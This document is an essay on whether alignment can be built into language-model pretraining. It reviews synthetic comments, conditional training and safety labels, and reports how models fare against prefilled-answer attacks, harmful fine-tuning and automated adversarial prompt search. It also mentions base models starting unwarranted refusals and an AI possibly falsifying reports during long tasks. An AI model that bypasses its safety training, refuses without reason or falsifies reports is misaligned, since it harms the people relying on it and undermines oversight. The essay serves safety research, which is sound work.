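Reweighting can't supply examples of behaviour that the corpus lacks, so someone has to write them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a way to do this without listing every situation in advance. The researchers wrote a constitution of 35 articles covering subjects such as honesty, harm and personal autonomy. A language model then read part of a web document and added a first-person comment, citing the articles that applied. It did this for 51.4 million documents, about 10% of a 500-billion-token corpus. The comments averaged 53 tokens, and each followed a special marker that later opened the assistant's turn in chat.

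The annotated documents included everything a classifier had flagged as harmful, plus an equal amount of harmless text. In smaller experiments, commenting on only harmful or only harmless documents gave worse results than commenting on both. Those experiments also found that comments in the third person did little to help the model learn the constitution.

One test shows that the model, acting as an assistant, could use something it had learned from these comments. The researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article, then gave the model prompts where that article applied. Averaged over five articles, the model with comments in its pretraining text still cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after full fine-tuning, while a model without the comments never cited it. The test measured only citations, and citing a rule is easier than following it.

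Could a developer simply remove the bad conduct instead? *Beyond Safe Data* tests this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. The training text might include "drug B leads to heart failure", which is useful to a patient. The only harmful text runs the other way and explains which drug would cause heart failure. The researchers pretrained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of this text and taught them all to refuse harmful requests. They then attacked the models, either by writing the first words of the answer for them or by fine-tuning them on harmless data:

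| Pretraining text | Attack success, answer already begun | Attack success, after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful text rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful text removed, safety labels added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

A model that knows what a drug does can often work out which drug has a given effect, so it can answer a harmful question without having read the answer. Removing every mention of harmful effects brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The world is tiny and its sentences come from templates, so the percentages don't transfer to real models. But real models seem to face the same dilemma, because knowledge about poisons, software flaws or fraud is useful for preventing harm as well as for causing it. A developer has to teach the model when not to use such knowledge.

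So the first premise holds for conduct that developers can describe, and comments on millions of documents cover far more situations than a list of dilemmas. The premise is weakest for agents, because commenting on someone else's text isn't the same as acting, and web pages rarely show an assistant deciding whether to send an email.

### Giving it enough weight

The comments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* made up only 0.55% of the training tokens, so they barely reduced the effective sample size. General ability was largely unchanged, apart from a small drop in the larger models that received comments in a special final stage.

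Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested weighting more directly in an older paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They wanted the models to avoid offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and badly formatted Python code. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the corpus, and the researchers compared several ways of using the scores.

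One method multiplied each sentence's loss by the exponential of its score, the response weighting that theory recommends. The resulting models produced only slightly less unwanted text than ordinary ones and were noticeably less capable. Removing low-scoring documents worked much better but harmed general ability on two of the three tasks.

Conditional training worked best overall. Korbak and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence according to its score, trained on all the text as usual, and started each answer with the "good" marker. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The models matched ordinary ones on most tests of language ability, though they were worse at writing working code.

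Bayes' rule shows how this relates to weighting. For a text x,

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = p(x)\,\frac{p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{good})}$$

The fraction is a weight that depends on the response, but the model applies it when generating text rather than during training. The model can therefore still learn facts and grammar from the bad sentences. If only one sentence in a thousand were good, the weight on each good sentence could reach 1,000 without any example dominating the training loss, though the model would still have to learn what good text looks like from few examples.

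The second premise therefore looks sound for small additions and labels. It has the least support when taken literally, with developers reweighting the loss until the corpus resembles deployment.

### Calling it up with a prompt

After conditional training, the model is prompted with the "good" marker. LAION's *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* gives a toy example in which document labels turn a base model into either a helpful or an unhelpful chatbot, with no instruction tuning. But avoiding swear words is much simpler than behaving like a good assistant, and one example doesn't show that the method works reliably.

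Research on how little training a base model needs before it follows instructions offers better evidence. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models on 1,030 good responses with the instructions deleted. The models therefore saw what answers look like but never which question each one answered. A judge model compared their answers with those of a model fine-tuned on the full pairs, where 50% would mean equal quality:

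| Change to Llama 2 7B | Win rate against the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Fine-tuned on responses alone | 43.3% |
| Fine-tuned on school mathematics problems | 23.7% |
| Fine-tuned on poems | 22.9% |
| Fine-tuned on chess games | 2.1% |
| Three handwritten rules, no training | 24.4% |

A model fine-tuned only on poems would still write a recipe when asked for one. The three rules make the model more likely to stop as its answer gets longer, make it less likely to repeat words, and raise or lower the probability of 15 particular words or symbols throughout the answer. Removing any one rule cut the win rate to between 10% and 16%.

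Hewitt and colleagues also found a likely reason why so little is enough. They gave the base model an instruction with two good responses, one written for that instruction and one written for a different instruction. The base model assigned the matching response a higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. So the base model can usually match answers to instructions already, but it assigns both responses a lower probability than some other kind of text, such as another question.

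Because the base model might already have seen instruction data in pretraining, Hewitt and colleagues repeated the main tests on an OLMo model whose developers hadn't deliberately included any. Response-only training gave this model a win rate of 43.7%. It may still have learned the skill in pretraining, since ordinary web pages contain plenty of questions and answers.

An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently reached similar results in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, using human raters as well as a judge model. Across three datasets, raters accepted an average of 90% of the answers from Gemma 2 9B after response-only training. When raters compared response-only models based on Llama 3.1 8B with instruction-tuned models, they called 72% to 82% of the pairs a tie, but favoured instruction tuning in most of the rest. Showing a base model a few example responses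 in the prompt also worked well, without any training.

These experiments come close to showing that post-training is replaceable for the bare ability to answer, since a long enough prompt can take the place of a thousand training examples. But they mostly measured whether an answer was helpful, and helpfulness isn't the part of post-training that matters most for safety. The handwritten rules suppress words including "I", "We" and "Should", because base models used them to begin unwarranted refusals. Suppressing these words would presumably make justified refusals rarer too.

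The base model could recognise a harmful request, but it needed examples of refusals to learn that refusing was the right response. An and colleagues added 100 to 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary responses, again without the requests that had prompted them. The models then refused many harmful requests, at rates approaching those of models that had seen the requests, though they needed more examples to reach those rates. Each refusal explained the policy behind it, which indicated what sort of request was being refused.

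*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* doesn't test full replacement, because all its models went through supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations. In the main version, a model following the constitution wrote the responses in those conversations. When the researchers instead used the original responses to the same prompts, which didn't match the pretraining text, the advantage on moral dilemmas largely disappeared. Opening the assistant's turn with the marker from pretraining made little difference, so the marker alone didn't connect the values in the model to the assistant.

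The third premise is therefore false as stated, at least for current methods. Models still need a little post-training. A thousand responses have a large effect, but their content determines which character from the corpus the model will play.

### Surviving later training

Even if a base model behaved perfectly, developers would still want to train it with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and long tasks. Reweighted pretraining could therefore replace only the part of post-training that shapes behaviour, and the good behaviour it instils in the model would have to persist through the rest of the training.

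*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports the effects of training its finished models on 60,000 examples from chemistry education. Compliance with plainly harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and including comments from the start of pretraining gave no clear protection. The models pretrained with those comments kept their lead on questions about the constitution and on moral dilemmas, although their scores fell. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought harmful compliance back to about 2% for every model, including those with no special pretraining.

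*Beyond Safe Data* reports the same dependence on a small amount of later data. Its larger, 1.7-billion-parameter models learned to label each stretch of text as safe or unsafe and to stop after an unsafe one. A simulated attacker then fine-tuned them, with or without two precautions by the model's provider. The provider mixed about 30 of the original fine-tuning examples into the attacker's data and changed the chat template so that every answer began with a safety label.

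| Attacker's data | Attack success with precautions | Attack success without them |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0% | 20.75% |
| Harmful instructions and answers | 7% | 79.5% |

Thirty examples is very little post-training, but the protection largely failed without them and the template. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave both out.

Neither study used reinforcement learning after its intervention. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* lists whether the effects survive reinforcement learning as an open problem, and evidence from other work is discouraging. After reinforcement learning, OpenAI's aligned documents had no consistent effect on agents, and the charter documents in one of the trading experiments lost most of their effect.

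### Learning from its own mistakes

Ortega and colleagues proposed having experts correct a model's own actions, but a fixed corpus can't supply those corrections. Safety labels are a partial alternative, because a model trained on them learns to check text as it goes along, whoever wrote it.

*Beyond Safe Data* split each pretraining document into segments of about 100 words and used a small safety classifier to label each segment as safe or unsafe. It inserted the label into the text straight after the segment, and added an end-of-document marker after each unsafe label. When the finished model answers a question, it generates the same kind of labels for its own text, and an unsafe label stops the answer. This works even if an attacker has written the opening of a compliant answer for the model.

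Here, models that saw the labels from pretraining onwards recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for models that learned them only in fine-tuning, but they also raised slightly more false alarms. The gap in recognition narrowed in larger models, up to 4 billion parameters, because the models that learned the labels late improved quickly with size.

So a model can learn from other people's text to monitor its own output. But the method only detects the kinds of harm that the classifier covers, and the model responds by stopping. Suppose an agent guesses that a customer has approved a refund and then treats the guess as a fact. Each sentence it writes afterwards is harmless and plausible, so the safety label would stay "safe" until the agent made the wrong payment.

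Searching for adversarial prompts shows the same limit. Korbak and colleagues had another language model look for prompts that would provoke unwanted text, with each round building on the most successful prompts so far. Their best models were much harder to provoke than ordinary ones, but the failures were still increasing after ten rounds. To fix such failures, a developer has to find out what that particular model writes and train it on corrections. The developer could add those corrections to the corpus and pretrain again, but that would only be a slow and expensive form of post-training.

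### Where replacement breaks down

The answer depends on which mismatch the developer is trying to correct:

| Mismatch | What stands in the way of replacement | What pretraining can do |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift | Mainly the supply of suitable text, since repetition soon stops helping | Often enough by itself, if the right responses are in the corpus |
| Response shift | A prompt doesn't reliably select the wanted response, and later training can weaken it | Make the wanted response more common and easier to select |
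| Missing support | Nobody has written the situation into the corpus | Cover it through synthetic text, if developers think of it |
| Self-generated inputs | The corpus doesn't contain the model's own mistakes | Teach general habits of checking |

Ordinary chat falls mainly in the response-shift row, which requires a final selection step, while agents fall in all four rows at once. Improving the corpus also doesn't fix a faulty reward.

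### What pretraining can add

Even if changes to pretraining cannot replace post-training, they might reduce the amount of post-training a model needs, make the results more durable, or cover situations that post-training misses. These three weaker claims are often confused with the claim that post-training can be replaced.

Some evidence suggests that less post-training may be needed. Model spec midtraining, for instance, greatly reduced the number of fine-tuning examples required. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* varied the share of safety prompts in fine-tuning from 0% to 60%, and models with comments in their pretraining text resisted attacks better than the others at every share. With or without the comments, attack success dropped sharply once fine-tuning included any safety prompts and fell little further beyond 5%.

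The evidence on durability is mixed. Early exposure often helps a skill survive later fine-tuning, and safety labels learned in pretraining lasted longer under hostile fine-tuning than labels learned only afterwards. But refusals in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* were just as fragile with the comments as without them. Korbak and colleagues found that models with markers throughout training did better than models that received them only in the last half or the last tenth. Their scores on personal information were 0.0013, 0.0018 and 0.0023 respectively, where lower is better. However, the models with markers throughout had also seen more labelled text, so they may have done better because they had more of this training, not because it began earlier. The comparison also left out reinforcement learning, which the researchers had tried without getting competitive results.

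Coverage is the most promising of the three. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested its models on two-option dilemmas about AI conduct that the training data didn't target, such as whether to report fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. After identical fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model with comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option about 18 points less often than the model without them. Adding more safety prompts to fine-tuning had little effect on these choices, so more of the usual post-training wouldn't have closed the gap.

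The researchers also found that comments introduced only at the end of pretraining didn't help on the dilemmas, but did at least as much as early comments to help the model resist attacks. Their conclusion that alignment must begin at the start is therefore too strong. In a smaller experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, early comments improved the dilemma score by only about 2 points. The increase to 18 points in the larger experiment is encouraging, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and each version had a single run.

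The measure is also a very indirect test of how a model would act. The models were too small to give clear answers in their own words, so the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two options. A model that assigns a higher probability to the honest option might still falsify a report during a long task.

### The case for steering later

A developer could accept all of this evidence and still prefer to leave pretraining unchanged, first because changing it takes much more compute. Writing the comments for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* took about 13,000 GPU-hours, and pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model took another 6,300. Generating the fine-tuning conversations took 160. If the developer rewrote the constitution, redoing the comments and pretraining would take about 120 times as much compute as generating new conversations, not counting the short fine-tuning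 run.

That ratio overstates the burden for a large developer in one respect. The cost of writing comments depends on the number of documents, not the size of the model trained on them, so it would be a much smaller share of the budget for a frontier model. But repeating the pretraining run would cost far more and cause a much longer delay. A team can test a change to fine-tuning in days, while a change to pretraining may have to wait for the next model.

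Speed matters because specifications contain mistakes, which developers often discover only when people use the model. If values from pretraining resist later training, that durability is a disadvantage when the values were badly chosen. About a tenth of the comments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* included facts about the assistant's identity, such as its name or the laboratory that made it. A company that put such details into its corpus would have to train them out if it renamed the product.

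Many developers build on the same base model, and one that strongly favours a single character will serve some of them badly. A hospital may want a cautious assistant, a novelist may want convincing villains, and a moderation team needs a model that can recognise abuse and write examples of it. Conditional training avoids part of this problem because the model learns both kinds of text and whoever uses the base model picks the marker, but this also lets them pick the "bad" marker.

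The case for steering later is weakest where the original developer won't control the later stages, as with openly released weights. It also assumes that a neutral corpus exists, but filters already favour some kinds of text, and web pages already contain advice about ibuprofen and ideas about how an AI behaves. A developer who leaves these alone has still chosen a starting point, without looking at it closely.

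Developers can avoid some of the conflict by developing and testing a reward model through fine-tuning, then using it in pretraining once it works well, as suggested on the Alignment Forum page for *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Principles that seldom change, such as not helping with mass violence, would be good candidates for the corpus. The assistant's name, its tone and the details of what it may discuss could stay in post-training, where mistakes are easy to correct.
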